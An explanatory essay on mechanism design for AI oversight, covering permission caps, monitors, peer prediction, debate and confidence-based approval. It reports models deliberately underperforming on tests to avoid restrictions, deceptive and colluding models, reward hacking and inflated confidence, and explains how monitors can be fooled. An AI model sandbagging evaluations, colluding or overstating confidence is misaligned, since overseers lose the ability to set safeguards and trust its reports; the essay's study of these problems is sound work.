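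What the designer can achieve also depends on what she can measure. If she can observe both the system's action and the situation exactly, she can set a reward for every combination of the two and get the behaviour she wants. If she can measure neither, rewards are useless. Bergemann, Koh and Morris focus on the case where she can see or restrict the action but can't tell whether it suits the situation.

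### Capping what a system may do

Suppose an AI system decides what share of a repair budget to spend. The right share, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The designer wants the system to spend exactly *θ*, which only the system can see, and her loss is the square of the error. The system prefers to spend *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. She can't tell whether it has overspent on a particular repair, but she can cap its spending.

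With a cap of *a*, the system spends *θ* + *b* or *a*, whichever is smaller, so raising the cap slightly changes its spending only if *θ* is above *a* − *b*. A higher cap does harm when *θ* is between *a* − *b* and *a*, because the system is already spending too much, and helps when *θ* is above *a*, because it is spending too little. The harm and the benefit balance when these two ranges have equal widths, which means *b* = 1 − *a*. The best cap is therefore 1 − *b*, as long as *b* is no more than 1/2.

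Let *c* be the largest share the system can spend. A cap above *c* has no effect, so the ideal cap is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*. The result depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased.

| Ability *c* | Bias if *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1 | Ideal cap | Bias if *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c* | Ideal cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
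| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias rises with ability, the designer would like to cap the most able system at 0.70. But that system can deliberately underperform on the test, pass as one with an ability of 0.75, and get a cap of 0.75. To prevent this, she must never lower the cap as measured ability rises. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that her best choice is then a single cap for all systems, so testing does not help her. If abilities are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75.

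In this example, the common cap adds little to her loss. With the most capable system, her average loss is 0.055, compared with 0.054 under the ideal cap for that system and 0.072 with no cap. If she ignored the system and always spent half the budget, she would lose 0.083.

If more able systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew every system's ability and bias. The ideal cap rises with ability, so an able system that underperformed on the test would only get a tighter cap. A weaker, more biased system would benefit from the looser cap, but it can't pass the test.

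Bias may also be highest at intermediate levels of ability. In that case, the designer sets the same cap for a range of intermediate systems and a looser cap for systems that prove they are more capable.

This assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with ability, which is among the least certain things about AI. Suppose she thinks more capable systems are less biased when the opposite is true. She gives the most capable system a cap of 0.90 and loses 0.063 on average, which is more than she would lose with the common cap but less than with no cap. She won't discover her mistake from the test scores, because the system has a strong incentive to score well.

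AI companies already base permissions on tests. Bergemann, Koh and Morris quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. These safeguards also protect against misuse by people, so they don't necessarily limit what a model itself prefers to do. Where they do, a model that anticipates them has a reason to underperform on the tests.

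### When bias is uncertain

A designer may know what a system can do but not how biased it is. Suppose that every system can spend any amount and can claim to have any bias. The designer believes the bias has mean *b̄* and variance *σ*². She can't sort systems by offering a choice of caps, because more biased systems want looser caps and she wants to give them tighter ones. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that she does best with a single cap of

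1 − √(*b̄*² + *σ*²),

provided that no possible bias is higher than the cap. This is the earlier rule, with the average of the squared bias in place of the square of a known bias.

For setting the cap, average bias and uncertainty are therefore substitutes. A system with a bias of 0.25 gets a cap of 0.75, and so does one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. With no cap and no limit on what they can spend, the designer's average loss would be 0.0625 with either system. Under the cap, her average loss falls to 0.042 with the predictable system and 0.038 with the unpredictable one. The cap restrains the unpredictable system most when its bias is high and leaves it useful freedom when its bias is low.

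Reducing average bias and reducing uncertainty are *complements*, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. The table shows the designer's loss under the best cap.

| Average bias | Bias known exactly | Bias equally likely to be 0.2 above or below average | Gain from certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.003 |

A designer gives a less biased system more freedom, so she has more to gain from knowing how it will use that freedom. If the average bias is above a third, a little uncertainty reduces her loss.

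Bergemann, Koh and Morris use the term *interpretability* for low variance, after research that tries to explain how AI models work inside. But their calculation compares systems from different training methods, some of which produce more predictable biases than others. It doesn't imply that studying a particular system could do harm, because a designer who learns more about that system can always keep the cap she would have set without the new information.

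Whether the designer can set a cap also affects which training method she should choose. In one of the paper's examples, methods that reduce average bias make the remaining bias harder to predict. A designer who gives the system full freedom chooses a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One who can set the best cap chooses a method with a lower average bias, 0.28, but a higher standard deviation, 0.20.

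### Two systems with opposed biases

A designer with two AI systems may be able to use one system's bias to correct the other's. Suppose each system manages its own budget, and the right share to spend is the same for both. One prefers to spend 0.2 too much and the other 0.2 too little. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which system prefers to overspend.

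She can penalise both systems for disagreeing. If the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, each system gives up most of its bias to get closer to the other. Each ends up 0.02 away from the right action, which is midway between them. A larger penalty would bring them even closer.

Equal penalties don't work if the biases are unequal in size. With biases of 0.2 and −0.4, a large penalty would bring both systems to the average of their preferred actions, which is 0.1 too low. The designer must penalise the second system about twice as heavily, so that it moves twice as far. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show how to construct such *coupled rewards* whenever the biases always point in opposite directions and the designer knows a formula that gives one from the other. The remaining disagreement shows how large the biases are, and the rewards adjust each system's incentives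 to match. In the only Nash equilibrium, both actions are then as close to the right one as the designer likes.

The assumption about the biases is strong. If both systems prefer to spend 0.2 too much, they never disagree, so the penalty has no effect. Two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, could easily have this problem. Bergemann, Koh and Morris leave open how to design the rewards when the biases could be any pair of numbers.

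### Limiting what a system knows or decides

A designer who only wants advice from an AI system can restrict what she tells it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a treatment that would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. The AI system has either the designer's aim or the opposite one, and she doesn't know which. Without its advice, she treats nobody.

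Suppose she tells the system about an attribute that 40% of patients have, and asks what share of patients with it, and of those without it, the treatment would help. In the best case, the treatment helps exactly those with the attribute, and the system reports this. She treats them and gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile system could report that the treatment helps nobody with the attribute and two thirds of those without it. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits what she already knows and she can't detect the lie. She then treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom the treatment helps, and loses 0.6 per patient.

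She can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that few patients have. Suppose the treatment helps only 25% of patients, and 1% have the attribute. The system can persuade her to treat that 1%, but not the other 99%, because she would treat them only if the treatment helped at least half of them. The most she can gain or lose is 0.01 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang find that, as a designer worries more about the worst case, she should stop relying on the system first for groups in which the treatment helps nearly everyone or hardly anyone. She should rely on the system longest for groups in which the treatment helps about half, where her own information is least useful.

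When an AI system's values differ from a person's but are not completely opposed to them, the range of decisions she delegates matters more. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked when she should let the system make any decision for her. Under some technical conditions, this requires almost perfect alignment, because it is rational only if she would agree with the system about which of any two actions is better once she learned its beliefs and values. If they disagreed about even one pair of actions, she could face a choice in which only that disagreement mattered, and she would do better to decide for herself.

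Delegating a particular decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal chance. Alice can open it and receive that amount, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and gets $2 on average. An adviser can rule out one of the two wrong amounts before deciding for her. If he shares her values, he leaves the box closed when only −$5 and $3 remain, which raises her overall average to $2.33.

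In the example, though, the adviser is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more or $3 less than Alice does. When he values it at $4 more, he always opens it, and when he values it at $3 less, he opens it only after ruling out −$5. Alice then gets $1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. Misalignment harms her only when it is large enough to change a decision. If the adviser valued opening the box at only 50 cents more or less than she does, he would make the same choices as an adviser who shared her values.

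A system may also have options that a person lacks. In another of the paper's examples, Alice chooses well among three boxes and gets $0.67 per box on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values who can also reach two better boxes gets $1.90. Alice could pay this agent a fee and still get more than she would alone. But the extra options could also be worse than hers, and a misaligned agent might take them.

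### Changing permissions over time

So far, the designer has set her rules once, but in practice she can widen or narrow a system's access as it builds up a record. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to systems whose types change over time. It separates a system's ability from its *authorisation*, which is what the rules let it do. The designer can then use future access to reward honesty and good behaviour now.

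For the same reason, telling a system everything can backfire. Suppose a system has taken a test that decides whether it will have access next month, which is worth 10 points to it. It had an even chance of passing. Misbehaving this month would gain it 4 points, but it would certainly lose any access it had earned. If the designer keeps the result secret, the system would lose 5 points on average by misbehaving, more than the 4 it would gain, so it behaves. If she reveals that it failed, it has nothing to lose and misbehaves. Tian shows that better monitoring can't hurt a designer who is free to discard information, but that disclosing all of it may not be best.

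Tian also separates what it takes to keep a system honest from what it takes to keep it obedient. The designer has to let the system benefit from its private information, or it won't report honestly. When a system can misstate its type in only one direction, the standard formula for this benefit may be wrong, so Tian adds a *verification rent* to correct it. Hidden actions instead limit what behaviour the designer can bring about at all.

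If what a system knew about itself at the start gradually becomes irrelevant, the designer can relax the restrictions that kept its first report honest. This is a reason to increase the system's freedom in stages. But the designer may still need restrictions that prevent hidden misbehaviour, so a long record of honest reports doesn't always justify more access.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

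These theories add a promised reward to whatever a system already values, as a wage adds to a worker's enjoyment of a job. Bergemann, Koh and Morris suggest that training may give systems something like real preferences, or that "preferences" may only summarise consistent choices. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models' preferences became more coherent as the models grew. But a system can choose consistently and still ignore a promised reward.

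There is more direct evidence that some systems respond to expected consequences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris cite tests in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also describe how similar behaviour could arise without anticipation. If developers retrain systems they catch misbehaving, the remaining misbehaviour will be the kind that escapes detection. Promising a reward for honesty wouldn't change a system that acts this way out of habit. Further training might, but it could also change what the system values, and the designer's beliefs about its type would then be out of date.

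A cap that software enforces depends less on these assumptions. It works on a system that ignores promises, as long as the system can't get around the software.

The designer must also keep to the rules she announces. Suppose bias rises with ability, and she has promised every system a cap of 0.75. A system that shows an ability of 1 also reveals a bias of 0.3, and she would now like to lower its cap to 0.70. If it expects this, it will underperform on the test. Bergemann, Koh and Morris assume that she never revises the rules in response to what she learns, and they leave the case where she does to future work. It is hard for a company to make such a promise if it expects to update its policies often.

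Most of their results also guarantee only that the desired behaviour is one equilibrium, possibly among several, and don't rule out collusion. Even coupled rewards, which have a single equilibrium, are vulnerable if the systems can make deals. With biases of 0.2 and −0.4, both systems act almost correctly and together lose about 0.20 by their own values. If they agreed to act 0.1 too low, they would together lose only 0.18. The first system would be worse off, so the second would have to compensate it, perhaps with a favour on another task. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which language models divided up markets between them without being told to collude.

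Finally, the theory assumes that systems never make mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues make a similar assumption but admit it rarely holds for *neural networks*, the kind of program behind current AI systems. They argue that their result on unrestricted delegation still gives a lower bound, because an error-prone and opaque system would be even harder to trust.

Errors matter more when penalties are unlimited. Bergemann, Koh and Morris often assign a reward of minus infinity to unwanted actions. This is harmless if it represents software blocking the action. But if it represents a punishment, even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the action by mistake makes the system's expected reward minus infinity, whatever else it does. In one of their mechanisms, which scores systems on one another's reports, all the systems receive this penalty if any one of them takes a wrong action.

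A large but finite penalty can also cause trouble. Suppose a task is worth 1 point to a system when it goes well, and the system slips 1% of the time. If the penalty for slipping is more than 99 points, the system would do better to refuse the task. Under logit choice, larger penalties make slips rarer, but a system that has misread an instruction doesn't know it is about to incur a penalty.

Permission caps are much more robust to errors. Suppose bias falls with ability, and a system with an ability of 1 scores only 0.75 because it misunderstood part of the test. It gets a cap of 0.75 instead of 0.90, and the designer's average loss rises from 0.009 to 0.012.

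## How can overseers be given the right incentives when they are biased or err?

A cap on an AI system's spending works only if somebody sets it sensibly and enforces it, and whoever does so has aims and weaknesses too. Hurwicz (2007) took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard an unfaithful wife because the guards couldn't be trusted either. If every guard needs another guard, the result is an infinite regress.

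Hurwicz rejected some economists' claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by departing from it. He objected that this argument considers only the moves that the rules allow. Suppose a bidder values an object at $40 and faces a rival bid of $30 in a second-price auction. Honest bidding gains her $10. If she can pay the auctioneer $2 to discard the rival's bid, the price falls to zero and she gains $38 after the bribe. Since bribery gains her $28 more than honest bidding, a $100 fine deters her only if her chance of being caught is above 28%. Hurwicz added that people who normally obey the rules may stop if everyone else is cheating.

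Hurwicz didn't think the chain of guards had to be endless. Some rules can be enforced without a guard. For example, spikes at a car park exit slash the tyres of anyone driving the wrong way. Some judges and officials enforce rules because they believe in them. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and ambitious officials may expose it to advance their careers. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last. But the circle works only if being watched makes each guard honest, and it would fail if three guards agreed to share the treasure.

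### A weak monitor for a stronger system

An AI system may be overseen by another AI. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* considers a monitor that can't do the task but can tell how biased a stronger system is, perhaps by reading the reasoning the system writes before it acts. In the earlier repair budget example, where the human's loss is the squared error in spending, suppose the system's bias is 0.3 with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The monitor is also biased and would like the system to overspend by 0.1.

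The human can let the monitor approve or reject the system. A rejected system must spend exactly half the budget. She can instead let the monitor restrict the system's spending with a cap or a minimum, or let it set the system's rewards.

| Monitor's power | Human's loss if the system is unbiased | Human's loss if its bias is 0.3 | Best for the human when *p* is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 | below 9% |
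| Restrict spending | 0.003 | 0.063 | 9% to 12% |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | above 12% |

With only the first power, the monitor approves the system in both cases. The human would rather it rejected the biased system, because spending half the budget every time would reduce her loss from 0.090 to 0.083. But the monitor's bias makes the system's overspending look less serious to it, so the monitor would reject only a system with a bias above about 0.41.

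A monitor that can restrict spending caps the biased system at 0.9, which helps the human, although she would have set the cap at 0.7. It also makes the unbiased system spend at least 0.2, which harms her. If the monitor can set rewards, it replaces the system's bias with its own, so the system always spends 0.1 too much. The monitor always prefers more power, but the human should give it more only if the stronger system poses enough of a risk to her. If the system is biased 5% of the time, she should let the monitor set rewards only if the monitor's own bias is below about 0.06.

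These comparisons require her to know the monitor's bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show that she can do better knowing only an upper limit on it. She writes a list of reward schedules, one for each bias the system might have, and the monitor picks one. Each schedule cancels the bias it is meant for. It also permits two absurd actions, with rewards set so that the system takes one only if the monitor picked the wrong schedule.

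Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the absurd actions are to spend 160% of the budget or to take back 60% of it. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 might understate the system's bias by 0.1, hoping that the system will overspend by 0.1. The system does so 90% of the time, but when the right share is above 0.9, it spends 160% of the budget. The monitor's average loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it picks the right schedule. So the monitor picks the right schedule, and the system spends exactly what the human wants.

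The construction assumes that the monitor never misreads the system. If it honestly misjudges the bias by 0.05 in either direction, the system takes an absurd action 5% of the time, and the human loses 0.022 on average. She would lose about 0.013 on average if the same monitor could set rewards freely and its errors were as often too high as too low. A human who is more worried that her monitor will make mistakes than that it will be disloyal should therefore leave out the absurd actions.

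### Scoring reports against one another

When nobody can observe either the truth or the bias, the designer may still be able to compare several participants' reports, because what one participant knows is evidence about what another will say.

Suppose two AI inspectors test a machine that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, both tests come back clear. If it is faulty, exactly one inspector finds the fault. The human wants both inspectors to approve the machine only if it is safe, but each prefers to approve it regardless of its test result. An inspector whose test is clear believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other's is clear too. An inspector that finds a fault knows that the other's test is clear. These probabilities come from an example by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, who use the quadratic score to reward each report according to how well the belief associated with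 it predicts the other inspector's report.

| | Other reports "clear" | Other reports "fault" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports "clear" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports "fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other inspector is honest, an inspector whose test is clear expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting that, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from inventing a fault. An inspector that finds a fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. In both cases, the inspector gains 2/9 more by being honest. A second part of the reward cancels whatever the inspector gains from approving, and an unlimited penalty blocks any action other than the one the human wants.

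As in Crémer and McLean's auction, the designer has to know exactly what each type believes about the others. There is also a bad equilibrium in which the first inspector always reports a fault and the second always reports a clear test, and neither can gain by changing its report. The human then learns nothing and no machine is ever approved. The first inspector prefers this equilibrium because it scores 1 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest.

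Economists call such schemes *peer prediction*. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one for language models, and it doesn't require the designer to know the participants' beliefs. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that one participant would write the answer it did, both before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

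log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If the source's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source scores −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, without using any correct answers. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly worked less well.

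Qiu and colleagues explain the small expert's success by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out much of the case with little help from the informant, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, so a misleading informant does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and gets a lower score. In their tests, direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer scores still picked out honest models that were more than 100 times the expert's size.

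But an expert's size alone doesn't predict how well it will do. When one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model answered honestly and another answered deceptively, an expert with half a billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. An expert from the same family with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%. A designer therefore has to test experts on questions with known answers.

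How well the method works also depends on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, models' average peer scores had a correlation of 0.80 with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the scores favoured the less accurate answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in scientific subjects because models disagree less there about what to expect. Direct grading is the better choice if a strong, trustworthy judge is available. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, direct grades were positively correlated with correctness, while peer scores were negatively correlated with it.

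### Agreement without information

In theory, if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium under these scores, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still close to an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts from the same population. Neither result covers groups that deceive together.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of one model. A 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive copies lower than the honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert still scored the honest copies higher when two were deceptive, but its results varied by subject when three were. The deceptive copies had received the same instruction to deceive but hadn't planned together. Most of the deception in these experiments came from such instructions,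 though the method also worked on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

Participants can also agree on worthless reports without meaning to deceive anybody. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes *uninformative* equilibria, in which everyone makes the same report whatever they privately know. If a participant expects the others to do this, her own information doesn't help her match their reports, so she has no reason to use it.

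One remedy, used in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), is to make such agreements pay less than the truth. This remedy is limited when the designer doesn't know the beliefs that participants share. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved for a large class of mechanisms that some agreement to swap labels, such as calling every good essay "bad" and every bad one "good", then pays at least as much as honesty. If the designer also asks each participant for only a single report, she can't guarantee that honesty is even one equilibrium among several. Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, found that the number of dishonest reports she must accept grows at least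 as fast as the logarithm of the number of participants.

Swapped labels at least preserve the information. A more common problem is that students grading one another's essays may glance at length and formatting instead of reading carefully. Suppose each student gets $2 whenever her grade matches a classmate's. Careful readers match 80% of the time, and reading takes 10 cents' worth of effort, so each expects to gain $1.50. If everyone grades by length, they always match and gain $2. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when such low-effort signals exist, no mechanism that uses only the reports, without advance knowledge of how they are related, can guarantee that honest effort is the best equilibrium for everyone.

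Language models also share signals that take little effort to produce, such as a writing style. To check whether their scores merely rewarded similar answers, Qiu and colleagues mixed models from different developers and, in a separate test, used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The method still worked, but models trained for a long time on these scores might discover a shared style that raises their scores.

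Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. Suppose students grade essays and a teaching assistant regrades some of them. When he regrades an essay, the student who graded it gets $2 if her grade matches his and nothing if it doesn't. When he doesn't, she gets a fixed amount. Her grade matches his 80% of the time if she reads carefully and 50% of the time if she only glances at the essay, so careful reading earns her an extra 60 cents on average when he checks. If she values the extra effort at 10 cents, careful reading is worthwhile when he checks more than one essay in six, whatever the other students do.

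If the teacher also paid students $2 for matching one another on the unchecked essays, she would need more checks. Honest students would still expect $1.50. If students all graded by length, they would expect $2 minus $1 times the share of essays checked, so honesty would pay better only if the assistant checked more than half the essays. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the applicable peer-prediction mechanisms they knew of, spot checks alone need fewer trusted grades than spot checks combined with peer prediction. But spot checks require someone who can produce a trusted grade, and there may be no such person for the hardest questions put to AI systems.

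### Raters who shade their feedback

Raters who care how an AI system will behave may exaggerate their preferences when comparing its answers, but reinforcement learning from human feedback usually treats these comparisons as honest, if noisy.

Suppose five people rate how much an assistant should joke. Four mildly dislike jokes, and each would lose 1 point if the assistant joked and gain 1 if it were serious. The fifth likes jokes and would gain 3 points if it joked and lose 3 if it were serious. A system that adds up their ratings makes the assistant serious, by 4 points to 3. If the fifth rater reports 5 points instead of 3, the assistant jokes, and the group is worse off.

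Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one such rater can do almost unlimited damage to an existing method for learning from people who disagree. They also proved that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method will in some cases give them at most 1/*k* of the total benefit they could have had. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either can be a very poor choice for the group. The 1/*k* limit describes the worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

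Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method estimates what each rater values, takes the median of the estimates for each feature of the answers, and judges every possible behaviour by the least favourable values that fit the data. In the example, the median rater dislikes jokes, so the fifth rater can't change the result by exaggerating. This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently. Even then, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because it estimates values from a limited number of comparisons. A rater's possible gain from misreporting shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover everything the system might do, whereas ordinary training needs good coverage only of the best behaviour.

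A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If jokes really were worth 5 points to the fifth rater, the assistant ought to joke, but using the median would keep it serious. Adding raters wouldn't help if one in five always felt this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that their method approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase.

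### Paying raters whose skill is unknown

Most paid raters don't care how the system behaves, but they may be unskilled or label images without looking at them. A payment rule can deal with both problems only if it fits what the raters expect of one another.

Suppose 90% of the images show cats and 10% show dogs, and each rater identifies an image correctly 80% of the time.

| | Chance that another rater sees a cat | Chance that another rater sees a dog |
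| --- | --- | --- |
| She sees a cat | 78% | 22% |
| She sees a dog | 62% | 38% |

If the company pays $1 for any match, a rater who sees a dog still does better by reporting a cat. To make honesty a rater's best response when others are honest, the company has to pay between 1.6 and 3.6 times as much for a match on "dog" as for a match on "cat". A company that wrongly believed half the images were dogs might see no reason to do this. It would then receive the label "cat" for nearly every image, and might draw the wrong conclusions about both the images and the raters.

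A company that isn't sure of the proportions can choose a rule that works for many of them. If it pays three times as much for a match on "dog", honest reporting is a rater's best strategy whether dogs make up 5% or 20% of the images. The mechanism in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cautious rule of this kind, which usually costs more than necessary. As reports come in, it estimates how the raters' observations are related, narrows the range of possibilities the rule must cover, and lowers the payments. It keeps honesty optimal with high probability throughout, so the reports used for these estimates stay reliable.

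The total overpayment, compared with what a company that knew everything from the start would pay, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average overpayment per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism can do substantially better in the worst case.

Their guarantee assumes that raters don't mind risk and care only about the current round's pay. A rater who looked further ahead might give misleading answers early on to keep later payments high. The guarantee is also only that honesty is an equilibrium, so it doesn't protect the company from raters who collude.

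### Debate before a judge who errs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for their answers and a judge, human or machine, picks a winner. Each system then has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which the judge might have missed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018.

The judge can settle a dispute without being able to answer the question herself. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The judge asks the one she doubts for the subtotals of the two halves and checks that they add up to its total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the other system points to it. After ten such steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up, so she makes only eleven simple checks in all. But if she gets each check right 98% of the time, she has only an 80% chance of getting all eleven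 right, and many arguments don't divide as neatly as a sum.

Judges' errors do less harm if the systems choose which answer to defend. Suppose a system defending the truth beats one defending a falsehood with probability *q*, and each system wins half the time when both defend the same answer.

| | Opponent defends the truth | Opponent defends the falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defends the truth | 1/2 | *q* |
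| Defends the falsehood | 1 − *q* | 1/2 |

If *q* is above 1/2, defending the truth is a dominant strategy, so both systems give the true answer even to a judge who is right only 60% of the time. If *q* is 45% because the falsehood is easier to argue for, both systems defend the falsehood and she is always wrong. The judge therefore doesn't need high average accuracy, but she must be more likely than not to favour the truth on each question. If she is more likely to favour the falsehood on one question in ten, and the systems know which ones, she gets all of those questions wrong, however good she is at the rest.

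The systems must also be able to identify the truth and act only to win. If both make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

Experiments give debate some support. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers, although persuasive models might have been expected to fool the judge more often. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* cites a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which a second model criticised the first model's work before a language model judged it. This reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. The result is only indirect evidence about debate, because the critic, unlike an opponent in a debate, had no answer of its own.

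### Confidence as a licence to act

An overseer who can't check every action may ask the system how sure it is and let it act alone when it reports high confidence. If the system gains from acting alone, this gives it an incentive to overstate its confidence.

Suppose a company approves any action that its AI system says is at least 90% likely to succeed. It uses the quadratic score to reward accurate confidence, so claiming *r* when the true chance is *p* lowers the system's score by (*r* − *p*)² on average. If approval is worth 0.04 points to the system, it does best by claiming 90% whenever the true chance is between 70% and 90%. If the chances in that range are evenly spread, the actions it rates 90% likely to succeed will succeed only 80% of the time.

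Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that when some tasks are beyond a system's reliable ability, it can't in general be as helpful as possible, state its confidence accurately and always act without asking, though it can do any two of these. A system that asks permission when unsure gives up autonomy, one that inflates its confidence gives up accuracy, and one that takes on only safe actions gives up some usefulness.

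The conflict remains under a gradual approval rule. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the system maximises −(*r* − *p*)² + 0.04*r*, so it adds 0.02 to every report. Lovén and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the company's best rule, even though it encourages exaggeration. Exaggeration is also slow to detect, because halving its size roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

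The company can still approve the right actions if it knows how much the system gains from approval. In the example, the system exaggerates by at most 20 percentage points, so a threshold of 95% approves actions that are at least 75% likely to succeed. Approving only actions that are at least 90% likely to succeed would require a threshold of 110%, which is impossible, so the company would have to make approval less valuable to the system or penalize inaccuracy more. If approval were worth only 0.01 points, the system would exaggerate by at most 10 percentage points, and a threshold of 100% would be enough.

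Lovén and colleagues tested their five hypotheses with language models by generating several answers and keeping the best-scoring one, and confirmed all of them in three model families. This method selects whatever the score favours, so the experiment is better evidence about the reward than about how often deployed systems exaggerate.

They suggest two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. One relies on commitment, and the other separates the roles so that whoever states the confidence level has no stake in the approval. A separate forecaster could be paid for accuracy alone, as long as it gains nothing when the system it assesses is allowed to act.
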